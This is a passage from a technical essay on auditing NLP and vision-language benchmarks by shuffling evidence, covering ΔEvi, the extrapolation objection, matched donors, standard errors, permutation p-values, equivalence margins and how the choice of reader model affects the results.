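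One claim is "Lisbon is not the capital of Portugal", and its evidence is "Lisbon is the capital and largest city of Portugal". The reader correctly answers "refuted" because both contain "Lisbon" and the claim contains "not". It would give the same answer if the evidence were "Lisbon has mild winters".

Suppose the word "not" gives the right answer for 150 of the 200 supported and refuted claims, and the name check catches all 100 random sentences. Acc_full is 250 / 300 = 0.833. After a shuffle, nearly every claim comes with an unrelated sentence. If the reader abstains on all 300, it is right only about the 100 claims labelled "not enough information", so Acc_shuf is 0.333 and ΔEvi is 0.50. A perfect reader that also abstained on every mismatch would have a ΔEvi of 0.667. This reader gets three-quarters of that without checking whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim.

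More generally, when a reader abstains on almost everything, Acc_shuf is close to the share of items for which abstaining is correct:

ΔEvi ≈ Acc_full − share of "not enough information" labels

In that case, we learn almost nothing from the shuffle that we couldn't work out from the reader's ordinary accuracy and the label counts. NotEnoughInfo items make up a third of FEVER's test set and about a quarter of its training set, by Thorne and colleagues' count. If abstaining in Shao's audit means choosing this label, a ΔEvi of 0.68 would be slightly too high for a sample with equal numbers of each label. The 2,000 items probably had a different mix, and an audit packet should state the mix.

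Abstaining is a sensible response to unrelated evidence, but both a careful reader and the Lisbon reader do it, so randomly shuffling the evidence doesn't distinguish them.

Evidence of the kind used in the Lisbon example can teach a model this habit. Qiu and colleagues also ran their experiment on scientific claims using unrelated passages, instead of a placeholder, as the evidence for "not enough information". The classifier did very well on new items of the same kind. But when it was given 54 claims with evidence that human annotators had checked was relevant but insufficient, it recognised only 21.6% as insufficient and labelled 57.4% "supported". It seems to have learned to treat a shared topic as support.

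ΔEvi can also be large because the wrong evidence lowers a model's score. In *EngIntervene*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested models on engineering questions with the right images, with no images, and with images from other questions of the same type and engineering field. Several models did much worse with the wrong images than with none. These models described parts that weren't in the right image, and the scoring rules penalised those errors. The scores below are percentages averaged over four tasks.

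| Model | Right images | No images | Wrong images | Gain from right images | Harm from wrong images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-31B-IT | 48.00 | 38.55 | 18.52 | 9.45 | 20.03 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 49.50 | 36.17 | 29.27 | 13.33 | 6.90 |

The equivalent of ΔEvi is the sum of the last two columns, 29.48 points for Gemma and 20.23 for Qwen. Gemma therefore looks more dependent on the images, although Qwen gains more from having the right ones. An auditor needs a run without evidence to separate the two effects.

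### The extrapolation objection

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) raises a more general objection to shuffling, arguing that it can force a model to make predictions about combinations of inputs absent from its training data. For example, if a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status produces records of pregnant men. The model must still make a prediction for each of these records, but nothing in its training data determines what the prediction should be.

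They demonstrate the problem with a simulation in which the correct answer is known. The outcome depends on ten features:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

All ten features range from 0 to 1. The first five have equal weights in the outcome, so a measure of importance based on those weights should rank them equally. When all the features were independent, shuffling gave that result for linear models, random forests and neural networks.

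Hooker and Mentch then made x1 and x2 strongly correlated, with a correlation parameter of 0.9, and left the formula unchanged. Random forests and neural networks now ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9, which has a larger effect. Linear models still gave the right order.

This happens because a high x1 almost never occurs with a low x2 in the training data, but shuffling x1 creates many such pairs. A linear model extends the same straight line to them, which happens to be correct here. A random forest predicts by averaging nearby training examples, and for these pairs the nearest examples may be far away. Its prediction can therefore change a lot, and that change adds to the measured importance. In a smaller simulation where only x1 affected the outcome, this made the correlated x2 look more important than it was.

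Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeat the objection and test ways of limiting the shuffle to plausible combinations. In one test, a linear regression with interaction terms predicted house prices in Boston. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices was 84.3, so the shuffled model did much worse than a model that predicts the average price for every house. Allowing only plausible values of ZN reduced its importance from about 220 to 0.72.

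A different way of restricting the shuffle left it at 54, so the correction depends on which restriction is used. On the housing data, the effect was also much smaller for the random forest than for the regression, even though forests had done badly in the simulation.

A text passage is also normally about the same subject as its query, and a random shuffle breaks that relationship for nearly every item. An SNLI reader, for instance, learns from hypotheses that people wrote for a particular caption, but after a shuffle it might have to judge a hypothesis about a sleeping man against a caption about racing cars. A FEVER reader trained with random sentences has seen mismatched pairs before, but it has learned to associate them with a particular label. In both cases, the reader's behaviour on mismatched pairs is a poor guide to how it uses matching evidence.

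The objection is weaker if the auditor only wants to know whether the evidence has any effect. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that a related index, which measures how far an unrestricted shuffle moves a model's predictions, is zero only if the model ignores the shuffled feature. A reader that ignores its evidence will have a ΔEvi of zero however strange the pairings, so extrapolation can't make its ΔEvi positive. For any other reader, extrapolation can greatly distort the size of ΔEvi.

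### Matched donors and retraining

One remedy is to restrict the *donors*, the items that supply the replacement evidence. If the donor passage is about the same topic as the claim, a reader can't detect the swap by checking the topic. The Lisbon reader would fail this test because its ΔEvi would be zero. On its 200 supported and refuted claims, it would score 150 with the original evidence and 150 with other sentences about the same places and people. Matching donors on length also keeps the reader from reacting to unusually long or short evidence.

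A new passage that closely matches the original's topic may still contain the answer. Two annotators checked 250 passages that Qiu and colleagues had selected as relevant but insufficient, and found that 10.8% supported or refuted the claim, or were ambiguous or unusable. Each swap that leaves the answer in place makes ΔEvi smaller, so an auditor who matches on topic should check a sample of the new pairs by hand.

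An auditor can also choose donors by label. *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) compares *in-class* shuffles, where the donor has the same label as the item, with *out-class* shuffles, where it has a different one. The results below are for a model that combines its two inputs at the start. They are model-normalised perceptual scores, which give the drop in accuracy from shuffling as a percentage of the model's accuracy.

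| Shuffled input | Any donor | Same label | Different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a tweet (sentiment of tweets with images) | 65.00 | −0.04 | 97.34 |
| SNLI premise | 42.89 | 42.89 | 42.50 |
| SNLI hypothesis | 59.84 | 42.42 | 68.53 |

For tweets, text from another tweet with the same sentiment works as well as the original, because the model can get the label from the text without relating it to the image. For SNLI premises, it doesn't matter whether the replacement comes from an item with the same label, because a premise gives little information about the label without its hypothesis. SNLI hypotheses fall in between: they contain clues to the label, but the model also compares them with the premise.

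If evidence behaved like the text of the tweets, a random shuffle would give a large ΔEvi even though the reader never used the query. Comparing the two kinds of donor reveals this.

The comparison also shows that the effect of an ordinary shuffle depends on the label mix. With three equally common labels, about a third of random donors share the item's label, and the weighted average, (42.42 + 2 × 68.53) / 3 = 59.83, is almost exactly the value for any donor. In reconstructed HotpotQA, where nearly all items have the same label, about 93% of random donors do. A random shuffle there would hardly affect a reader that took its answers from clues in the evidence alone, so a ΔEvi near zero does little to show that the reader ignores the evidence.

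A stricter test chooses new evidence that supports a particular different answer. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) replaces the image in each medical question with one that fits a wrong option. A model that understands the image should switch to that option. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) keeps each FEVER claim but swaps in matched evidence that supports a different label. A model designed to take its answer from the evidence gave the new label about 46% of the time and kept the old one about 23% of the time. The Lisbon reader would always have kept the old label. These tests take more work than a random shuffle because someone has to find or write the new evidence and confirm its label.

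These swaps are informative only if the original evidence helps predict the outcome. Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, could learn little from swapping genetic data about drug targets because the data contained little information about the outcome.

The other main remedy is retraining, in which the auditor also shuffles the evidence in the training data, trains a new reader on it, and compares the two readers. The new reader was trained on mismatched pairs, so it doesn't have to extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch tried this on hourly bicycle rental records. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it for an existing random forest, but quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data, presumably because the other features supplied most of the same information.

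That result shows that retraining measures whether the evidence adds information that a reader can't learn from the query, not how much the original reader used the evidence. If the Lisbon test contained only the 200 supported and refuted claims, a reader trained on shuffled evidence could learn the same rule about "not" and score 0.75 again, giving the correct ΔEvi of zero. But retraining takes more compute, and it's impossible when the auditor can only send prompts to a commercial model.

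### Describing a shuffle

These choices can change ΔEvi as much as changing the reader can, so an audit packet has to describe the shuffle. It should specify whether donors could come from the whole test set, the training set, or only part of either. If the auditor matched donors on topic, length or label, the packet should include the exact rule and how the auditor handled items with no suitable donor.

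The auditor should also count the items whose evidence stayed the same. A random rearrangement leaves one item in place on average, whatever the size of the test set. That is negligible among 2,000 items but would be a quarter of the items in the museum example. Repeated evidence is a bigger problem, especially with matched donors. Most SNLI premises come with several hypotheses, and EngIntervene uses 2,275 distinct images a total of 3,936 times. If every item has ten possible donors and two of them have the same evidence as the item, a fifth of the swaps change nothing and ΔEvi comes out about a fifth too small. The auditor can avoid this by excluding all donors with identical evidence, not just the item itself.

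Finally, the packet should state whether the auditor retrained the reader. Shao doesn't state this directly, but the abstentions on FEVER make sense only if the reader was trained on the original pairs. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) is clearer about its own test of whether models use images to predict captions. It changes the image features only at evaluation time, without retraining the models, and averages over three fixed rearrangements of 50,000 captions. Because it calculates the difference for each caption separately, it can also report that shuffling made at least 98.6% of them harder to predict for every model. It notes that the captions came from the training data, so the result may not hold for new images.

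## How many shuffles, and how uncertain the result is

When an auditor repeats an evidence shuffle, ΔEvi can change for two reasons. A new shuffle gives the items different evidence, so the shuffled accuracy changes slightly even with the same items and reader. A new sample of items changes accuracy both with and without shuffling, because items differ in difficulty and in how much they depend on their evidence. Running more shuffles reduces the uncertainty from shuffling, but it doesn't measure how much the result would change with other items.

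*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the difference with two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and neither changes its answers, so rerunning them shows no variation in their scores. But if a model has an even chance of getting a randomly drawn question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of 2 could easily disappear on a new set of questions.

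An auditor who tests every item in a benchmark and makes claims only about those items can ignore item sampling. But the FEVER audit in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* used 2,000 items from a much larger dataset, so anyone who extends its results to the whole dataset needs to know how much the choice of items could have affected them.

### Eight shuffles or twenty

Shao used K = 8 shuffles per reader because of a limited budget, and recommends at least 20 for "production audits" without explaining why.

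A single shuffle can mislead, especially on a small dataset. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) estimates how long earlier text keeps helping a model predict later words, with shuffled text as the baseline. The main analysis used one shuffle. When the team repeated the shuffle 20 times on a subset of the documents, the estimated exponent had a standard deviation of up to about 0.20 in some of the smaller collections and below 0.1 in the larger ones. For French TED talks, the result from one shuffle could differ from the 20-shuffle average by about 0.28.

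Shao reports BERT's result on SNLI as 0.3671 ± 0.0036. The second number is the population standard deviation of the shuffled accuracies:

σ_shuf = √( Σ (a_k − ā)² / K )

Here a_k is the accuracy on shuffle k, and ā is the mean over all K shuffles. The standard deviation measures how far the accuracy on a typical shuffle lies from the mean. The standard error is smaller and measures how precisely the auditor knows the mean. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* gives the usual formula for the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values. In its example, blood-sugar readings from 36 people have a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, so the standard error of their mean is 30 / 6 = 5 mg/dL.

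With only eight values, dividing by K slightly underestimates the spread, and dividing by K − 1 corrects this. The corrected standard deviation for SNLI is 0.0038, and the standard error of the mean is 0.0038 / √8 = 0.0014. With 20 shuffles and the same spread, the standard error would be 0.0009, which makes no practical difference for a ΔEvi of 0.37.

A reader could easily mistake the paper's ± figures for standard errors, so Shao reran BERT with 50 shuffles. The standard deviation was about 0.004 on both SNLI and FEVER, which would make the standard error for eight shuffles about 0.0015. The paper's SNLI figure of 0.0036 clearly fits a standard deviation. Its FEVER figure of 0.0022 lies between the two values, so the check is less convincing there. If the true standard deviation is 0.004, eight shuffles would give a figure that low about 7% of the time.

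The spread on FEVER is small because the reader abstained on nearly every item in every shuffle. If it had abstained on all of them, every shuffle would have given the same accuracy and σ_shuf would have been zero. The same would be true with 20 items instead of 2,000, although a result from 20 items would be far less reliable.

### An interval for the sample of items

The auditor measures the uncertainty from item sampling by comparing each item's results before and after shuffling. Suppose an audit has 2,000 items, and shuffling changes 10% of them from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right.

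| Original evidence | Shuffled evidence | Items | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 200 | +1 |
| Wrong | Right | 120 | −1 |
| Same result both times | | 1,680 | 0 |

ΔEvi is the mean difference, (200 − 120) / 2,000 = 0.04. The variance of the differences is the share of items that changed minus the square of the mean, or 0.16 − 0.04² = 0.1584. The standard error follows from that:

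SE = √(variance of d / n) = √(0.1584 / 2,000) = 0.0089

The 95% interval is 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.0089, or 0.023 to 0.057. So ΔEvi is probably above zero, but the drop could be anywhere from about two points to nearly six. A bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the items at random, gives almost the same interval as long as it keeps each item's two results together.

By the same formula, BERT's ΔEvi of 0.6813 on 2,000 FEVER items has a standard error of at least about 0.010. This is nearly five times the ±0.0022 that Shao reports, so the ± figures cover little of the uncertainty. FEVER is strongly sensitive to evidence with either error estimate, but the larger one could change the conclusion when ΔEvi is small.

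Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons of this kind whenever two models answer the same questions. Pairing usually gives a smaller standard error because both models tend to miss the same questions. If the accuracies in the example were 0.70 and 0.66, treating them as two independent samples would give a standard error of 0.0147 and an interval from 0.011 to 0.069. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that the standard errors a popular evaluation program prints for each score can lead people to make this mistake.

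Readers can't work out the paired standard error from the two accuracies alone. Medical researchers have the same problem with published trials, and *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) shows how to recover the interval when the article gives a p-value. An audit packet can avoid the problem by stating how many items changed in each direction or including the result for every item.

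With several shuffles, the auditor should average each item's shuffled results before taking the difference. If a model answers an item correctly with the item's own evidence and in two of eight shuffles, the difference is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The 16,000 results from 2,000 items and eight shuffles are not independent, because the eight results for an item share the same query and label. Treating them as independent would wrongly shrink the standard error in the worked example from 0.0089 to 0.0031.

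Averaging makes the result more precise, but only up to a limit. In Miller's example, which concerns repeated answers from one model, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from differences between the questions.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. In SNLI, several hypotheses often share a premise, so a reader that misunderstands one premise may get all of its items wrong. Miller corrects for this by treating each group of related questions as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the standard error by only 10%. An auditor should therefore calculate the correction instead of guessing its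 size.

### P-values from shuffles

A permutation test checks whether the original pairing of items and evidence stands out among random pairings. Suppose an auditor runs m shuffles, and b of them give an accuracy at least as high as the original evidence does. The p-value is:

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The added 1s count the original pairing. If the right evidence doesn't help the reader, the original is one more random pairing, equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 accuracies. It comes first by luck with probability 1 / (m + 1), so the p-value can't be smaller than that.

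| Shuffles | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| 20 | 1/21 = 0.048 |
| 999 | 1/1,000 = 0.001 |

In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) found that many genetics researchers used b / m instead, which gives zero when no shuffle matches the original. With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, this formula gives a false positive 9.5% of the time when there is no effect. The problem is worse when researchers run many tests. If they test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will have a p-value of zero even if none has any effect, and no correction for multiple tests will remove them.

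By this test, eight shuffles cannot reach the usual 0.05 level, even on FEVER, where BERT's ΔEvi is about 300 times the spread between shuffles. This is no reason to doubt the FEVER result. As Phipson and Smyth explain, a test with few permutations is still valid but is less likely to detect an effect. Nineteen shuffles can reach 0.05, so the recommended 20 are just enough for a single test. An auditor who runs 12 tests, such as four readers on three datasets, and divides the threshold by 12 would need at least 239 shuffles for each test.

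The formula also restricts which shuffles an auditor may use. Hemerik and Goeman (2018), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that it works when the allowed shuffles form a group, meaning that undoing an allowed shuffle, or doing one after another, always gives another allowed shuffle. Shuffling among all items meets this condition, as does shuffling only within each topic. Requiring every item to receive evidence from an item with a different label does not, because two such shuffles in a row can give an item its own evidence back.

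It is sensible to never give an item its own evidence, but even this restriction breaks the condition. With thousands of items, the effect on the p-value is probably tiny. An auditor could use these restricted shuffles to estimate ΔEvi and a separate set of unrestricted shuffles to compute the p-value.

### What counts as near zero

A p-value doesn't show how large an effect is or whether it matters. If shuffled accuracies vary by only 0.002, a ΔEvi of 0.01 would probably exceed all 999 shuffled results and give p = 0.001, even though the right evidence adds only one percentage point of accuracy.

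Shao's procedure depends on that decision, because a ΔEvi "near zero" leads to reruns with stronger readers, and if it stays there, the benchmark goes into a warning region. But Shao never gives a number for "near zero". Shao counts the weak reader's result on SNLI, −0.010 ± 0.005, as near zero, even though the mean of eight shuffles with that spread has a standard error of only about 0.002. If shuffling were the only source of uncertainty, the result would be clearly below zero, meaning the reader did worse with the correct premises. But if the audit used 2,000 items and shuffling changed 16% of the results, as in the worked example, the standard error from item sampling would be about 0.009, and −0.010 would be only about one standard error below zero.

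Calling ΔEvi near zero whenever it isn't significantly different from zero would reward small audits, because with few items almost nothing is significant. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend an equivalence test here. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin.

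In the invented audits below, ΔEvi is 0.005 each time, shuffling changes 16% of the results, and the margin is ±0.02.

| Items | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within ±0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.028 to 0.038 | No | No |
| 4,000 | −0.005 to 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 40,000 | 0.002 to 0.008 | Yes | Yes |

The audit with 400 items is inconclusive. The audits with 4,000 and 40,000 items both support the claim that ΔEvi is near zero, and the larger one also detects a small real effect. In the earlier example, ΔEvi is 0.04, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.055. The whole interval is above the margin, so the evidence makes a difference large enough to matter.

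Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of items such a test needs when the true difference is zero:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √(share of items that change) / margin)²

For 16% and a margin of 0.02, this gives about 2,470 items, and halving the margin would multiply the number by four. With that many items, each one-sided test has an 80% chance of succeeding. Establishing equivalence requires both to succeed, and because they fail in different samples, this happens only 60% of the time, not 80% as Singh says. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80% and raises the requirement to about 3,430 items.

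An auditor has to set the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they can always choose one just wide enough to contain the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the narrowest margins its data would satisfy, but treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be. It considers one result inconclusive because the limit was as wide as ±0.427 standard deviations. Setting margins in advance is still rare in some areas. Singh checked 16 claims that a compressed language model was as good as the original, and none came with a margin stated beforehand.

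One evaluation that did so resembles an evidence shuffle. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score Korean translations out of 100. Some documents came from a single translation system, while others mixed passages from several systems and so were less consistent. The consistent documents scored 1.00 point lower on average, with a 90% interval from −2.05 to +0.04. That interval is within the margin of ±3 points, so the two kinds counted as equivalent. People asked to pick out the work of a single translator chose the consistent passage 87.3% of the time, so the inconsistency was easy to notice.

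Kim and colleagues also set a minimum of 0.667 for how closely the two kinds of document had to agree on the ranking of the systems. The observed agreement was 0.778, but the lower end of its interval was 0.539, which is below the minimum. Because the standard was fixed, readers can see that the data did not meet it.

No single margin suits every audit. *NOLLI* (2026) uses ±10 percentage points to compare scores on English and Korean puzzles, and counts differences of up to 4.8 points as equivalent even where they are statistically significant. By that standard, a ΔEvi of 0.04 would count as near zero. An auditor could base the margin on how people use the benchmark. If developers treat a two-point lead as progress, a two-point effect of the evidence is too large to count as near zero.

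### Chance agreement on MMStar

A permutation null can also show how much of an alarming number would arise by chance. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) used one in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* to audit MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. MMStar's builders had removed questions that language models could answer without the image. Degtiarev and colleagues ran three models, InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano, once with the images and once without.

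The share of models that answered correctly was the same with and without the image on 303 questions, or 20.2%. Every model was wrong both times on 164 of those questions, which may simply be too hard, so the 20.2% can't be read as the share of the benchmark that doesn't need its images. All three models were right without the image on only 26.

Some ties also happen by chance. If a model gets 80% of questions right with images and 40% right without them, and the two sets of results are unrelated, the results will still match on 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of the questions.

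To estimate the chance rate on MMStar, Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the saved no-image results between questions 999 times, keeping the three models' results for each question together. This preserved each model's accuracy and the similarities between models, but broke the link between a question's two results. It needed no new model runs, whereas 999 evidence shuffles on 1,500 questions would have needed about 1.5 million new answers per model.

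Ties occurred on 20.2% of questions in the observed data and on 17.0% on average in the shuffled data, an excess over chance of 3.2 points. None of the 999 shuffles reached 20.2%, so the p-value is 0.001, the smallest that 999 shuffles can give. The size of the excess is still uncertain. The 95% interval for the observed share, which reflects item sampling, runs from 18.2% to 22.3%. If the chance rate stays at 17.0%, the excess could be from about 1 to 5 points.

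The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6), where models might have learned the answer in training or be able to work it out from the text. In coarse perception, it was −1.7 points.

Degtiarev and colleagues also left out each model in turn:

| Models | Observed ties (%) | Expected by chance (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 20.2 | 17.0 | 3.2 |
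| Without InternVL3-8B | 27.9 | 24.1 | 3.7 |
| Without Ristretto-3B | 25.5 | 21.9 | 3.6 |
| Without gpt-5-nano | 34.4 | 26.7 | 7.7 |

The excess varies by 4.6 points and the raw share by 14.2, which is why they consider the excess more stable. In relative terms it is less stable, since its largest value is 2.4 times its smallest, compared with 1.7 times for the raw share. Part of the change in the raw share comes from having fewer models, because two models can produce only three different averages and so tie more often. The excess was positive in every case, with a p-value of 0.001, so its direction is much better established than its size.

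Refusals may explain why gpt-5-nano matters so much. When images were removed, the share of its replies with no answer the program could read rose from 10.3% to 67.5%. The share rose from zero to 20.5% for InternVL3-8B and from zero to 1.1% for Ristretto-3B. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, a question can seem to need its image when the model only declined to guess. An audit that removes evidence should therefore report how often each model refused.

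The same audit looked for possible errors in the answer key. On 134 questions, all the models that gave a readable answer chose the same option, which differed from the official answer. An earlier version of the program had found only 12 such questions because it filled in some of the models' answers from the answer key, which erased disagreements. The 134 questions are only candidates for human review, because models often make the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after shuffling.

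Degtiarev and colleagues then tried the method on HallusionBench, which has 951 yes/no questions about images. The excess there was 5.4 points, again with p = 0.001. HallusionBench's builders had marked which questions depend on the image, but ranking the questions by how much the image helped did not recover those labels. The AUC was 0.49, about what random ranking would give. The excess was at least larger for questions not marked as depending on the image (7.6 points) than for those that were (3.4 points). Degtiarev and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for four-option questions like those in MMStar, and have not yet tested it on other multiple-choice benchmarks.

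## Readers: how the audited model changes the answer

More shuffles and more items make ΔEvi more precise, but only for the reader tested. Another reader can give a very different result on the same items. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao first used a logistic regression on TF-IDF features (word counts that give rarer words more weight), then repeated the shuffles with four pretrained transformers: BERT, DistilBERT (a compressed BERT), ELECTRA-small, and SciBERT (a BERT trained on scientific papers). The ± figures are standard deviations between shuffles.

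| Reader | ΔEvi on SNLI | ΔEvi on FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.010 ± 0.005 | 0.13 |
| BERT | 0.3671 ± 0.0036 | 0.6813 ± 0.0022 |
| DistilBERT | 0.2954 ± 0.0051 | 0.6423 ± 0.0028 |
| ELECTRA-small | 0.2558 ± 0.0039 | 0.6428 ± 0.0042 |
| SciBERT | 0.2639 ± 0.0061 | 0.6580 ± 0.0025 |
| SciBERT, second seed | – | 0.6338 ± 0.0038 |

An auditor who stopped after the first row would have concluded that SNLI doesn't need its premises. On FEVER, the choice among these readers would not have changed the conclusion, although ΔEvi is about five times as large for the transformers.

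### Why logistic regression misses the premise

The first SNLI result correctly describes the logistic regression, which did no better with the right premises than with the wrong ones, but it is a false negative about SNLI. The people who labelled the test set read both sentences and mostly agreed with each other, and the four transformers lost 26 to 37 points of accuracy when given the wrong premises.

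As with metadata fields, a logistic regression on word counts weights each word separately and adds up the weighted counts. The word "running" in a premise therefore adds about the same amount to the "contradiction" score whatever the hypothesis says. In SNLI that amount should be close to zero. Workers wrote one hypothesis for each label from the same caption, so the words in a premise appear about equally often with all three labels. The premise helps predict the label only in combination with the hypothesis, and a sum of separate weights can't represent that combination.

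A hypothetical test about films shows the problem. The evidence states whether a film is in colour or in black and white, and the claim names the film and asserts one or the other. The four combinations of evidence and claim are equally common.

| Evidence | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| In colour | In colour | True |
| In colour | In black and white | False |
| In black and white | In colour | False |
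| In black and white | In black and white | True |

In the "true" rows, each of the two phrases appears once in the evidence and once in the claims, and the same holds for the "false" rows. The scores of the two true rows therefore have the same sum as those of the two false rows, whatever the weights, so the reader can't score both true rows high and both false rows low. It learns to assign a probability of 0.5 to every item, and ΔEvi is zero. A reader that compares the two phrases gets every item right and scores 0.5 with random evidence, so its ΔEvi is 0.5.

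This also casts some doubt on the 0.13 for FEVER. If the logistic regression can hardly compare a claim with its evidence, it probably relied on words in the evidence that tend to go with a particular label. Text that someone supplied for the "not enough information" claims could easily contain such words. Shao does not explain the figure, but the conclusion about FEVER may be right even though it rests on a weak reader that links words to labels and hardly compares claims with evidence.

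### V-usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain formally why the reader matters. Their example is coded messages intercepted from an enemy. In Claude Shannon's information theory, the coded messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded ones, because unlimited computing power could break the code. But the coded messages are nearly useless to anyone with limited computing power.

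Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a *predictive family* V, the set of models that the observer may use. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, apply the measure to language datasets:

H_V(Y) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Y) for any model f in V

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) for any model f in V

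I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Y is the correct label, X is the input, ∅ is an empty input, and f[X](Y) is the probability model f gives the correct label after seeing X. The loss on an item is one bit if that probability is 0.5 and zero if it is 1. I_V is how many fewer bits are lost with the input than with an empty input.

An auditor wants to know what the evidence E adds for a reader that already has the query Q. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend the measure to such cases:

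I_V(E → Y | Q) = H_V(Y | Q) − H_V(Y | Q, E)

For logistic regression on the film test, both terms are one bit, so the difference is zero. If the family also contains models that compare the claim with the evidence, the second term falls to zero, so the evidence provides one bit.

The same pattern appears in SNLI, a real dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained BERT on the premises alone, the hypotheses alone and both together. Averaged over the three labels, BERT got about 0.00 bits from the premise, 0.57 from the hypothesis and 1.19 from both. So the premise adds about 0.62 bits when BERT also has the hypothesis, even though it provides almost none alone.

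V-usable information compares two models, one trained with the evidence and one without it, whereas ΔEvi uses a single reader and gives it wrong evidence instead of none. V-usable information also describes the best model in the family, which may not be the one in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that have the same one bit of V-usable information, although one makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time. Positive V-usable information therefore means that some model in the family could use the evidence, while ΔEvi measures whether the audited reader did.

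### A larger family may need the evidence less

A stronger reader can have a higher or lower ΔEvi, because the value of the evidence is a difference between two entropies that can both fall. Xu and colleagues prove that adding models to a family can only lower each entropy or leave it unchanged. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that a dataset is at least as easy for the larger family, provided that both families can model how common each label is, but their conclusion is about the whole input, not the value of the evidence.

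On the film test it does both. Suppose that each family below contains the one before it.

| Family | Loss from claim alone | Loss from claim and evidence | Value of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up word weights | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Can also compare claim and evidence | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Also knows the films | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The first family is too weak to use the evidence and the last one doesn't need it.

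The theorem applies only loosely to real readers. BERT and a current chatbot have different designs, and neither contains the other in the sense that the proof requires. The theorem also concerns the best model in a family, which training may not find. Xu and colleagues warn that a complex family can overfit a small dataset, so a larger reader may do worse than a smaller one when the auditor has few training items.

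### Readers that already know the answer

An auditor can often tell the two kinds of zero apart by also running the reader without evidence. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) did this for five open models on three fact-checking datasets, giving each model the claim alone and then with the correct evidence. The last column below follows from the precision and recall they report.

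| Model and dataset | Claim alone | With evidence | Gain | Share of most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B on HOVER | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.01 | about 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B on ClimateFEVER | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.01 | about 0.72 |
| Qwen3-32B on FEVEROUS | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.18 | about 0.5 |

On HOVER, Qwen3-32B had the sentences that settle each claim and still got 35% of the claims wrong, so it probably failed to use them. The same model gained 18 points on FEVEROUS, so it was a weak reader on HOVER but a reasonable one on FEVEROUS. On ClimateFEVER, Llama-3.1-70B was right about most claims before it saw any evidence. Prior knowledge may explain this, although always choosing the most common label would score 72%. The model still got 16% of the claims wrong with the evidence, so it may also have failed to use some of it.

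For current language models, prior knowledge is usually the bigger concern, because many can already use a short, relevant passage very well. *OKBench* (2025) tested models on automatically generated questions, with and without the passage containing the answer. With the passage, accuracy rose from 2.8% to 74.7% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 16.1% to 90.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. Accuracy with the passage levelled off at about 3 to 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

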